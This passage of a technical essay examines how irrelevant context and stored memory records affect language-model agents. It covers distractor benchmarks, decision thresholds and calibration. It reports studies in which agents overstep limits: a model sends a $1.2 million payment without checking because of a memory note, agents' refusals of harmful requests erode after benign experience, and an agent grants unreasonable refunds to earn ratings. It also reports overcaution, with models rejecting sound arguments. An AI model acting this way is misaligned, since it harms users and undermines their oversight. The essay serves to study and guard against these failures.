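This is partly because of how attention works. A language model chooses each new token using attention heads, components that take weighted averages over the earlier text. The weights in each head add up to 1, so any weight given to an added record leaves less for the rest of the prompt, including the question. If the record takes 20% of a head's weight and the relative weights of the other tokens stay the same, the question keeps 80% of the weight it had before. A model can learn to give useless text very little weight, but it has no step that deletes the text.

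In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a model is more likely to output any token that has already appeared in its prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. If the sentence "Japan is in Asia" comes before a question about which continent Greece is on, "Asia" becomes a more likely answer. The word "Asia" alone has the same effect, and even a random word such as "Promotion" becomes a more likely answer if it appears before the question. Such words normally have a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and including them in the prompt can multiply that by 10 to 100. The effect is stronger when the prompt contains a false statement than when it contains a true one.

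A tenfold increase in a tiny probability usually leaves the answer unchanged. On questions about capital cities, for example, Llama-3.1-8B still ranked the right answer first on average. Related text can even help. When asked what language people speak in Argentina, the same model favored continuations such as "love" and "football" until the prompt included a statement that Russians speak Russian. The researchers suppressed most of the effect by switching off between 3% and 11% of the model's attention heads, but the heads responsible differed by question type. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters.

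In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied why irrelevant text lowers a model's score for the correct answer. They put sentences like "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is". The added sentence lowered the score for "Berlin" even though it doesn't suggest another capital. They traced part of the drop to a small group of attention heads that shifted attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. These heads lowered the score mainly by contributing less from the question, while what they took from the irrelevant sentence barely reduced it.

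Recognising useless text may not be enough for a model to ignore it. Some of the attention heads that Kukreja and colleagues studied specialise in finding text that could answer the question, and those heads largely passed over the unrelated sentence. But the sentence affected other parts of the model, so the answer still lost support.

Preventing about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks, including GSM-IC and GSM-DC. It also kept most of the benefit of useful text. The method requires access to the model's internals, and a developer has to mark which part of the prompt is added context. All the models tested had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the models that run today's strongest agents may not have closely matching heads.

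### Distractors that look relevant

The broadest test of reasoning models is NoisyBench, from *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026). Its eleven datasets cover answering questions from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment (including a test of social bias) and using tools. Each of its 2,766 questions comes in four versions: with no distractor, with random documents, with unrelated chat history, and with a hard distractor, which looks relevant but doesn't help answer the question. The researchers removed distractors that gave away or changed the answer.

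| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

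Every kind of distractor lowered every model's score, and hard distractors lowered it the most. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest score without distractors but scored below gpt-oss-120b with hard ones, so a high score on clean questions is a poor guide to how well a model copes with misleading text.

These averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can drag down. The paper's headline drop of up to 80% is for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the last row, and is due in large part to one tool-use test on which that model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. By an ordinary average, the model's score fell 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. Gemini-2.5-Pro's fell from 80.2 to 57.0, which is still a large drop.

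The harm also varied widely between tasks. Hard distractors lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score only slightly on competition mathematics, from 87.7 to 83.2. On MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0, while gpt-oss-120b's fell only from 77.0 to 72.4. On the test of social bias, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5. The paper's text attributes that fall to random distractors, but its table lists 60.5 under hard distractors and 90.0 under random ones.

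The most important result for agents is that distractors cancelled the advantage of using tools. Lee and colleagues gave the models a document search, a calculator and a procedure for working in several steps. This improved performance when there were no distractors, but with any of the three kinds of distractor, the agent did worse than the same model answering directly. Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to accept whatever its tools return, and that a mistake in one step becomes input to the next. They didn't test these explanations separately, but the second resembles the error propagation in agents that store and imitate their own flawed runs.

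### Stronger models and hidden changes

Newer models look much steadier on average, at least when the extra text is meaningless. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four standard tests. The average accuracy of gpt-5.5, the steadiest model they ran without reasoning, changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any test.

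But the average can hide changes on individual questions. Let Δ<sub>*i*</sub> be a model's accuracy on question *i* with the extra text minus its accuracy without it, measured over repeated attempts. If the text raises accuracy by 30 points on one question and lowers it by 30 on another, the average of Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is zero, but the average of |Δ<sub>*i*</sub>|, which the researchers call instability, is 30 points. On the MMLU-Pro test, gpt-5.4's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points on average, but by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. For gpt-5.5, the drop on the worst-affected tenth was between 4.3 and 12.2 points, depending on the test. These figures are net of an estimate of what chance would produce.

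A developer can't easily predict which questions a model will answer less accurately because of the extra text. The changes in accuracy were uncorrelated between models, so text that lowers one model's accuracy on a question may have no effect on another's, or may raise it. A model's uncertainty about a question gave some indication of how much its accuracy would change, but not of whether it would rise or fall.

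For GSM-IC, Shi and colleagues chose problems that models could already solve. If an extra sentence can turn wrong answers right as well as right answers wrong, their test would mostly have shown the new errors. Some of the fall in accuracy from 95.0% to 72.4% may therefore reflect general instability. That instability wouldn't explain why sentences on the same topic as the problem did more harm than others.

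### Whether longer reasoning helps

In NoisyBench, the more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more the models wrote while reasoning and the less often they were right. This could mean that longer reasoning makes models less accurate, but the resemblance could also have caused both effects. A confusing distractor would give a model more to sort through and make it more likely to go wrong, even if the extra reasoning helped somewhat.

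Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and found that more of it helped up to a point. Having gpt-4.1 reason step by step reduced its loss on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Going from no reasoning to a low setting also made gpt-5.4 much steadier, but going from medium to high didn't reduce its worst losses any further. At the high setting, the model had largely stopped making calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. An agent given a plausible but inapplicable record is likely to make the same kinds of mistakes.

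Reasoning may help less when the distractor is meaningful. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but irrelevant details to 506 images that accompanied questions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell by 6.3 points. Five models that other teams had made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason at length lost 8.1 to 12.8 points. GPT-5 lost 3.6, so strong reasoning models don't necessarily do badly. When the models answered wrongly, they had often treated the added detail as evidence.

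Reasoning may help a model recover from meaningless clutter but also give it more chances to build on a misleading detail. That would reconcile these results, but it remains a guess because no single experiment here varies both the amount of reasoning and how relevant the distractor looks.

### Training models to ignore distractors

Lee and colleagues also compared ways of making three smaller models more robust. The simplest was a prompt designed to help a model navigate a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to reproduce correct answers to questions that came with distractors. Reinforcement learning had them attempt such questions and rewarded correct final answers. The last method added what the researchers call a rationale-aware reward, for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful information in the input before answering. Another model judged whether the model being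 trained had picked out the right part.

The table gives the harmonic means with hard distractors.

| Model | Untrained | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome and rationale rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

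Most of the improvement on the two smaller models came from the outcome reward, which rewards correct answers. The rationale reward added only about two points on each. The paper reports a much larger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, where adding the rationale reward gave an average of 55.5, compared with 38.1 for the outcome reward alone. But the eleven scores behind the 55.5 have a harmonic mean of 44.7, which reduces the gain from 17.4 points to 6.6.

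The reason to reward the rationale is that a correct answer doesn't prove the model ignored the distractor, since it may have guessed or learned the answer in earlier training. A wrong answer may come from missing knowledge or from distraction, and a reward for the final answer doesn't distinguish between them. During training with the extra reward, the share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell steadily.

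Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse on NoisyBench, whereas in Yoran and colleagues' experiments about 1,000 examples were enough to teach a model to ignore irrelevant text. The reason may be that Yoran and colleagues tested their model on the same kinds of questions it had trained on, while NoisyBench tests models that already reason well on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. The NoisyBench paper suggests that fine-tuning made the models forget some of that reasoning ability.

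GSM-DC provides some support for this explanation. When Yang and colleagues trained the very small LLaMA-3.2-1B on problems with many distractors, it got every step right on 78.0% of similar problems with distractors, compared with 35.9% after training on clean problems. The two versions did equally well on clean problems. But the version trained with many distractors scored only 18.6% on problems with more steps than any in training. Training with just a few distractors was worse than training with many, and it lowered accuracy on clean problems from 82.0% to 67.3%.

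The rationale reward trains a model to find the helpful part of its input. An agent with a memory bank must also notice when none of its records is helpful, which none of these methods directly teaches.

### From distractors to an agent's own records

In one respect, distractor tests exaggerate the harm of injecting all of an agent's records, because researchers make sure that distractors can't help, while some of the records can. The mostly irrelevant records in Xu and colleagues' coding runs barely changed the average success rate. The average could hide losses on individual tasks, but it suggests that a few useless records seldom ruin an ordinary coding job.

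In other respects, records are more dangerous than the text in these tests. They come from similar tasks, often in the same format, and they recommend an action. The locked-database record is much more like a hard distractor than a random document. Unrelated chat history, which resembles an agent's logs more than a document does, hurt Gemini-2.5-Pro on NoisyBench more than random documents did. Zhang and colleagues found that gpt-5.4 was least stable after earlier turns in which it had answered other questions from the same test, and they suggest this is because those turns look most like the task.

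How much harm a distractor does depends partly on whether a search returns it and partly on how the model responds to it, so resembling the relevant text doesn't always make a distractor worse. *MINTEval* (2026) inserted irrelevant sentences among simple facts that memory systems had to recall. Sentences from novels harmed a search-based system more than sentences written in the same style as the facts, because the search returned them more often. The type of sentence made little difference for a system with a trained memory or for a model given all the text. Among records that reach the model, those that partly overlap with the task can do more harm than those with very low or very high overlap.

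Even accurate records can interfere with one another. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models on requests where a user's stored preferences conflicted, and added up to six other records about the same area of the user's life. The extra records were plausible evidence about the user, but they made it harder for the models to keep track of which records conflicted.

Recognising that something is wrong may not be enough either. The agent that noticed the security bug still followed its note about stale tests. Leaving the note out helped, but an instruction to ignore irrelevant records probably would not have, because the note looked relevant.

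A filter that leaves records out will lose some useful ones, as the entailment test did. That test also compared two finished answers before choosing one, which agents often can't do. A coding agent can do something similar by attempting a task twice in separate copies of a repository, which takes roughly twice the computation. An agent that sends emails or changes a live database can't, because its first attempt has already had consequences.

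## How the cost of a mistake sets the bar for using memory

If an agent can't undo a remembered fix, it has to decide before trying it whether the record is likely enough to apply. The required likelihood depends on how much the agent would gain if the record applies and lose if it doesn't.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a record applies to the present task with probability *p*. If it applies, an agent that uses it ends up better off by *b* than if it had worked without it. If it doesn't apply, the agent ends up worse off by *c*. Using the record also costs *k* either way, in time and in space in the prompt. The expected gain from using it is

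*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* − *k*

which is positive only when

*p* > (*c* + *k*) / (*b* + *c*).

With *b* = 1 and *k* = 0, the bar is 0.5 if using a wrong record causes a loss of 1. A loss of 9 raises it to 0.9, because it takes nine successful uses to offset one mistake, and a loss of 99 raises it to 0.99. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a stored fix suits the database error in front of it. The fix is worth trying on a disposable test copy, where a mistake might waste a few minutes, but 80% falls well short of the bar on a live database full of customer data.

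The overhead of using a record, *k*, usually matters less. With *b* and *c* both at 1, a *k* of 0.1 raises the bar from 0.5 to 0.55. But once *k* is as large as *b*, no record is worth using, even if the agent is certain that it applies.

A high bar also leaves little room for error in *p*, which is hard to estimate. When using a wrong record means a loss of 99, an agent that believes a record is just over 99% likely to apply will use it. If the true probability is 95%, each use loses 4 on average. When the loss is only 1, the same error doesn't change the decision, because the agent should use the record at either probability.

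### Chow's reject option

The idea predates language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *r* for declining, the system should classify only when its most probable answer has a probability above 1 − *r*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *r* = 0.2, where the probability must exceed 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 and 0.96, so the system only needs to determine whether the probability is above the threshold.

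The rule for memory has the same form. Compared with declining, a correct classification lowers the loss by *r* and an error raises it by 1 − *r*. Substituting these for *b* and *c* gives a threshold of 1 − *r*. El-Yaniv and Wiener later called the general approach selective classification, according to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025).

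Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. That paper adds that the costs are usually unknown too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. It reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class, which is a precedent for holding different kinds of record to different standards.

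Declining to classify carries a fixed penalty in Chow's version, but the penalty for setting a record aside depends on how well the agent performs without it.

### A controller that penalises wrong records

Mehmet Iscan's *Learning When to Remember* builds this trade-off into the reward for a controller called RSCB-MC. The controller is a contextual bandit, a program that chooses from a fixed set of actions based on a description of the situation and learns from the reward that follows.

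The controller has seven actions. Four inject memory: the best-matching fix, a summary of the top three candidates, only highly specific evidence, or a broader set for cases where missing a valid record would be a serious mistake. In the other three, the controller injects nothing and either carries on without memory, explicitly declines what it found, or asks for clarification.

Sixteen features describe each situation:

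- Five cover the search results: the two best scores, the gap between them, how evenly the scores are spread, and the number of candidates.
- Five compare the old failure with the new one, by type of failure, the things named in it, commands, file paths and stack traces (the chain of function calls that led to an error).
- Three cover feedback: recent rejections in the session, and how often records were accepted or wrongly injected in similar contexts.
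- Three cover cost: the expected delay, the length of the text, and the space left in the prompt.

Comparing commands, paths and stack traces matters most when different errors look alike. Iscan reports that in the failures that prompted the project, only such signals distinguished a locked database from a stale migration.

The reward is 2 for a verified fix, 0.5 for correctly abstaining, and −4 for injecting a record that doesn't apply. The break-even point isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated from these figures. Let *p* be the probability that the record applies, and assume that injecting an applicable record always produces a verified fix. Injecting then has an expected reward of 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*). Abstaining is correct only when the record doesn't apply, so its expected reward is 0.5(1 − *p*). Injecting is better when *p* > 4.5/6.5, or about 0.69. The full reward also gives 1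 when a record is accepted. If every verified fix earned that too, the threshold would fall to 0.60.

Neither number describes exactly what the controller does, because it doesn't treat its match scores as probabilities, it subtracts a further penalty for the estimated risk of a wrong injection, and a safety rule can override its choice. Iscan also tried penalties from 1 to 8, which by the same arithmetic would move the threshold from 0.43 to 0.81, but warns that in the current software, changing the size of a reward may not change which action the controller picks.

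On 200 test cases, RSCB-MC succeeded in 60.5% and injected no wrong records. Ordinary similarity search succeeded in 50.0% and injected wrong records in 17.5%. Success meant injecting a useful record or safely abstaining, according to labels stored in advance. The test was a deterministic replay in which no language model tried to fix anything, so it doesn't show that a live agent would repair more bugs.

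The controller's caution also led to mistakes. In a separate test of 56 cases, it declined to use memory every time, which was the wrong choice in 42.9% of them. On 32 look-alike errors, it injected nothing harmful, but neither did a plain search with an option to abstain, and neither would a program that never used memory.

### Whether a model raises the bar when told the stakes

A simpler design would tell the model the penalty for a mistake and let it decide. The evidence comes from models choosing whether to answer a question, not whether to use a record, but the arithmetic is the same. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) scores abstaining as 0 and subtracts λ for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

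The models' stated confidence appropriately stayed about the same as the penalty rose, since a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be correct. But the models kept answering even when the penalty far outweighed the reward. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that they would have scored better if software had applied a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards. Their stated confidence was therefore useful, but they didn't use it to decide when to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt.

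In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), however, Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when the instructions set a higher confidence threshold. An explicit threshold may be easier to follow than a penalty, from which the model must work out the threshold itself. The review also cites a study in which leading models did refuse more as the penalty grew, though not by the right amount. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision on its own or split it into separate steps for answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value.

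For a costly action, it therefore seems safer for software to do the comparison than to trust a sentence about the stakes.

### When setting memory aside is the costly choice

A strict bar for using a record can do harm if the agent performs badly without it. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability *q* when it works alone, always succeeds with a record that applies, and always fails with one that doesn't. If success is worth 1 more than failure, following a record that applies raises the expected value by 1 − *q*, and following one that doesn't lowers it by *q*. The agent therefore breaks even when the record has probability *q* of applying. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time on its own should follow a record with a 30% chance of applying, while one that succeeds 95% of the time should follow a record only if its chance of applying is above 95%.

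In this calculation, the importance of the task doesn't change the bar for using memory. If failure becomes ten times as bad, the gain from a right record and the loss from a wrong one both grow tenfold, so the bar stays the same. High stakes raise the bar only when following a wrong record does more harm than an ordinary failure, for instance by deleting data instead of leaving a bug unfixed.

If *D* is that extra damage, the threshold becomes (*q* + *D*)/(1 + *D*). With *D* = 9, even the agent that succeeds only 20% of the time should use a record only if it is more than 92% likely to apply. So the objection holds for tasks where the agent's own failure is as bad as anything a wrong record could cause, but is much weaker where a record might prompt an irreversible step.

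Apart from small deductions for overhead, RSCB-MC's reward for wrongly abstaining from memory is zero, whether or not the agent goes on to solve the problem. A better reward would compare the result with what the agent achieves without memory.

### Records that warn and records that permit

A remembered failure may be most valuable when a mistake would be serious. An agent that ignored memory whenever the stakes were high would disregard its note that a certain command once wiped a customer's files, or its record of a user's allergy when that user asks for a recipe.

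The same formula covers this, because *b* and *c* depend on which action the record supports. Suppose a deletion might destroy something worth 99, and the time spent on a check is worth 1. Following a record that warns against the deletion gains 99 if the danger is real and loses 1 if it isn't, so the agent should follow it at any probability above 0.01. Following a record that permits skipping the check saves 1 if the record applies and loses 99 if it doesn't, so the agent needs a probability above 0.99. The thresholds differ, although the stakes are the same, because the first record adds a precaution and the second removes one.

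Liang and colleagues, who devised the stale-test experiments, also studied records that remove a precaution. They had Claude models do 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me," and the model wrote itself a note. In a new session, the model faced a much more serious task, where checking the details would reveal a reason to consult the user. Another model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9.

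The table shows how often the models acted without asking on 100 everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit, in percent.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Model's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 33.7 | 79.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 57.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 39.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 17.0 | 16.1 |
| Fable 5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

In one payment task, Sonnet 4.6 had a note from a session in which the user had let it delete some benchmark results without checking. It then sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten attempts. Without the note, it questioned the account every time. In both conditions, the prompt included a general instruction to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted, but this didn't offset the note.

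Part of the problem is that the notes overstate the user's permission. A model acting as judge rated 93% of them as broader than what the user had said. Better wording might not be enough, because the rate of unsafe action was still 79.1% among notes rated as fairly narrow, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. Developers therefore need to read the notes and also test what an agent does with them.

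Warnings can also do harm. In another experiment, models wrote notes to be rigorous after users complained that uncritical feedback had let their errors through. The models later reviewed 40 sound arguments. Without the notes, they claimed to find a flaw in at most 4% of reviews. With the notes, four of the five models did so in 46% to 65%. Fable 5, which the permission notes hardly affected, reached 54%. A warning that makes an agent reject good work does much more harm than a wasted check, so the bar for using it should be higher than 0.01.

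### How ordinary successes erode caution

A record can make an agent less cautious even if it never mentions permission. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of ordinary software repairs, and it distilled strategies from them. Before the repairs, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

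In the same study, a customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B went through 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until about the 60th, then abruptly got worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The result comes from one simulated history, tested on ten questions at a time, so it shows that a single episode can abruptly worsen an agent's behaviour but not how often that happens.

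Shao and colleagues next told their agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. The coding agent's refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%, but the agent was still far less cautious than it had been without memory.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found the same pattern more widely. After seven models collected experience from only harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, they carried out more harmful requests on all three safety tests. On one test of browser agents, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a follow-up with a different memory system, GPT-4o reached 51%, but only 38% when the researchers replaced the records with extra instructions of the same length, which shows that the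 content of the records caused the increase rather than the longer prompt.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the records of successful runs, which show how to complete a task but rarely when to stop. Some of the increase, however, reflects greater skill rather than less caution. Depending on the model, they attributed between 18% and 39% of the household cases that had turned unsafe to records that had only helped the agent format its commands correctly. Those agents might have carried out the harmful request earlier if they had known how.

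That explanation doesn't cover agents that previously refused. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that recognised the danger of microwaving a phone and declined. When given general instructions for household tasks, the agent still noted the danger but switched the microwave on. Across five small or mid-sized models and three sets of tasks, adding harmless skills raised accuracy on legitimate tasks and the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action, each by an average of 10.3 percentage points.

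Agents acted unsafely most often when given skills that matched the request. Unsafe actions occurred in 53.4% of those runs, compared with 43.4% with random skills from the same collection and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. The matched skills applied in the narrow sense that they described the right steps, but they did not cover whether the agent should take those steps for this request. A gate that checks only whether a procedure fits the task would therefore let them through.

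Agents that rewrite their own instructions can turn a convenient workflow into a standing permission. In *SEABench* (2026), cases where such updates made it seem acceptable to skip confirmation or authorisation had a failure rate of 45.0%. Across all case types, the failure rate was 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.8% for Kimi K2.5.

Zhao and colleagues found that storing refusals as well as successes largely stopped GPT-4o's safety from declining. But it also lowered the agent's success on harmless tasks, because the agent began to refuse those too. A remembered refusal is a kind of warning, and the agent applied it where it didn't belong, as happened with the notes about rigour.

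### Checking the record or asking a person

An agent can also check whether a record applies before using it. Suppose the check costs *d* and is always right. The agent can then use the record if it applies and work alone if it doesn't, for an expected gain of *pb* − *d*. Leaving out *k*, checking beats ignoring the record when *p* > *d*/*b*, and beats using it unchecked when *p* < 1 − *d*/*c*.

With *b* = 1, *c* = 99 and *d* = 0.1, checking is the best choice for any probability between 0.1 and about 0.999. The lower limit doesn't depend on *c*. If a reliable check is easy, the agent shouldn't ignore a record that has a 20% chance of being useful just because the task is dangerous. For the locked database, one such check might be to see whether another process has the file open.

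Real checks miss some of the records that don't apply. If this one missed 5% of them, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 99, or 4.95, for each inapplicable record. Checking and then using a record would then be better than leaving it alone only if *p* exceeded (4.95 + 0.1)/(1 + 4.95), or about 0.85. That is lower than 0.99 but still demanding.

The best evidence for checking comes from Zhang and colleagues, who added a program that checked each action before the agent carried it out and ended the run if it classified the action as unsafe. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B. "Done" is the percentage of legitimate tasks completed, and "unsafe" is the percentage of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action.

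| Agent | Household: done | Household: unsafe | Online tools: done | Online tools: unsafe | Computer use: done | Computer use: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 62.2 | 71.3 | 69.2 | 22.8 | 50.8 | 53.8 |
| Skills | 70.3 | 86.7 | 79.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| No skills, actions checked | 62.2 | 38.7 | 58.8 | 6.9 | 50.8 | 16.9 |
| Skills, actions checked | 67.6 | 44.0 | 71.9 | 6.9 | 52.3 | 20.0 |

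In all three settings, the agent completed slightly more legitimate tasks and took far fewer unsafe actions when it kept its skills and a program checked its actions than when it discarded the skills. Checking removed much of the skills' benefit, especially in computer use, and the 44.0% rate of unsafe actions in the household setting was still very high. The program judged the action and not the record, so it could miss a wrong fix that looks harmless.

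Checking can help with deliberately misleading records too. In *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a safety prompt cut Qwen3-235B's rate of unsafe answers from 76.9% to 49.1%, and adding a tool for correcting memories cut it to 20.4%.

Asking a person makes sense when the agent can't settle the question itself, such as whether an old permission covers a new payment. Liang and colleagues suggest storing each permission with its scope and who granted it, and having the software ask before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. But questions can bother users, and the permission notes Liang and colleagues describe began with users who were tired of being asked. Asking only before irreversible steps would leave most chores uninterrupted.

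The software would still need to identify which steps are dangerous, and an agent in a hurry may never find out. In one test, a Sonnet 4.6 agent had a note, written after it deleted a helper script, saying that the user valued speed. When the user later mentioned a suggested fix for unreliable logins, the agent turned on a setting without opening the configuration file. The file would have shown that the setting lets people in without an identity check whenever the identity service times out.

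## Confidence, calibration and gates on retrieval

An agent can use a break-even probability only if it can estimate how likely a record is to apply. The agent's input doesn't include that likelihood, so most gates rely on indirect signals, usually a measure of the model's confidence in its answer.

What a gate needs to know is memory value, the difference a record would make on this particular task. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) work out what this implies in *Know Before You Fetch*, a study of when a question-answering model should retrieve passages. Suppose a gate turns retrieval on for a share *s* of the questions, and compare it with a program that picks the same share at random. The gate comes out ahead by

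*s* × (average gain on the questions it picked − average gain on all questions).

If retrieval adds 2 percentage points on average but 6 points on the half of cases that the gate picks, the gate beats picking half at random by 2 points overall (3 points rather than 1). A gate that relies on a signal unrelated to the gain from retrieval does no better than choosing at random, even if the signal predicts something else well.

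Retrieval turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. Even a gate that chooses perfectly for each question beats always retrieving or never retrieving, whichever is better, by only the smaller of those two rates. If retrieval corrects 30% of answers and makes 3% wrong, always retrieving is already within 3 points of a perfect gate.

### The signals a gate can use

The most common signal is the model's confidence without memory. The model drafts an answer, and software either averages the log-probabilities of the draft's tokens or asks the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) reduces the computation by having the model write only a short draft. It then measures either the entropy of the model's predictions (how widely they spread over possible next tokens) or the gap between the two most likely tokens. Low confidence suggests that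 the agent has room to improve, but the draft provides no information about a record that the model hasn't seen.

A gate can also have the model answer with and without the record and compare its confidence in the two answers. This signal depends on what the record contains, but a misleading record can make the model more confident in a wrong answer.

The retriever provides evidence through the similarity score of the best match and the margin between that score and the next one. The software can also sample several answers and count how many agree, though this requires extra runs.

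### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an agent judges 100 retrieved records and states a probability that each one applies.

| Stated probability | Number of records | Share that applied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 75% | 20 points |
| 70% | 40 | 60% | 10 points |
| 30% | 20 | 30% | 0 points |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each row:

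ECE = 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12.

In general, with *N* cases sorted into bins by confidence, ECE is the sum over bins of (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|, where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of cases in bin *b*. This average can hide the most important gap. An agent that required 90% confidence before a risky step would act on the records in the top row of this table, a quarter of which don't apply.

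An agent can have a low ECE and still be unable to tell good records from bad. In the example, 60 of the 100 records apply. An agent that said "60%" every time would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help it choose between records. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the agent that always says 60%, about 0.68 for the agent in the table, and 1 for perfect ranking.

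*BrowseConf* (2025) found that the web agents it tested were badly calibrated, but were more often right when they stated higher confidence. On a test of hard searches, even the best agent was right only 53% of the time when it stated 90–94% confidence. But accuracy was close to zero when agents stated less than 70% confidence, and more than double the overall average when they stated above 95%.

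Whether poor calibration matters depends on how the developer sets the threshold. If the developer picks the cut-off that worked best on past cases, only the ranking of the confidence scores matters. Dong and colleagues corrected their model's confidence scores, which lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of questions from 0.334 to 0.061. No decision changed in any of the 50 combinations they checked. If the software instead compares a stated probability with a threshold calculated from costs, the probability itself has to be accurate.

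The signals also differ in how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. In a small test on 100 trivia questions, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that the stated confidence of two models had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three further samples had AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790. All three further samples agreed with six of the 17 wrong answers. However, switching between equivalent prompts changed stated confidence enough to move 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

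In Dong and colleagues' four tests on a large Wikipedia index, retriever scores had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76 for separating passages that corrected a wrong answer from passages that spoiled a right one. The model's confidence without retrieval scored 0.68 to 0.74. The retriever scores did better than the weak link between similarity and value might suggest, but this measure excludes questions whose result didn't change, which made up most of the data in the earlier study that found a correlation of 0.09. On a smaller, cleaner pool of trivia passages, retriever scores were close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.52.

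More thinking doesn't reliably make a model's confidence more accurate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, calibration got slightly worse on trivia and much worse on logic problems.

### How earlier gates decided when to search

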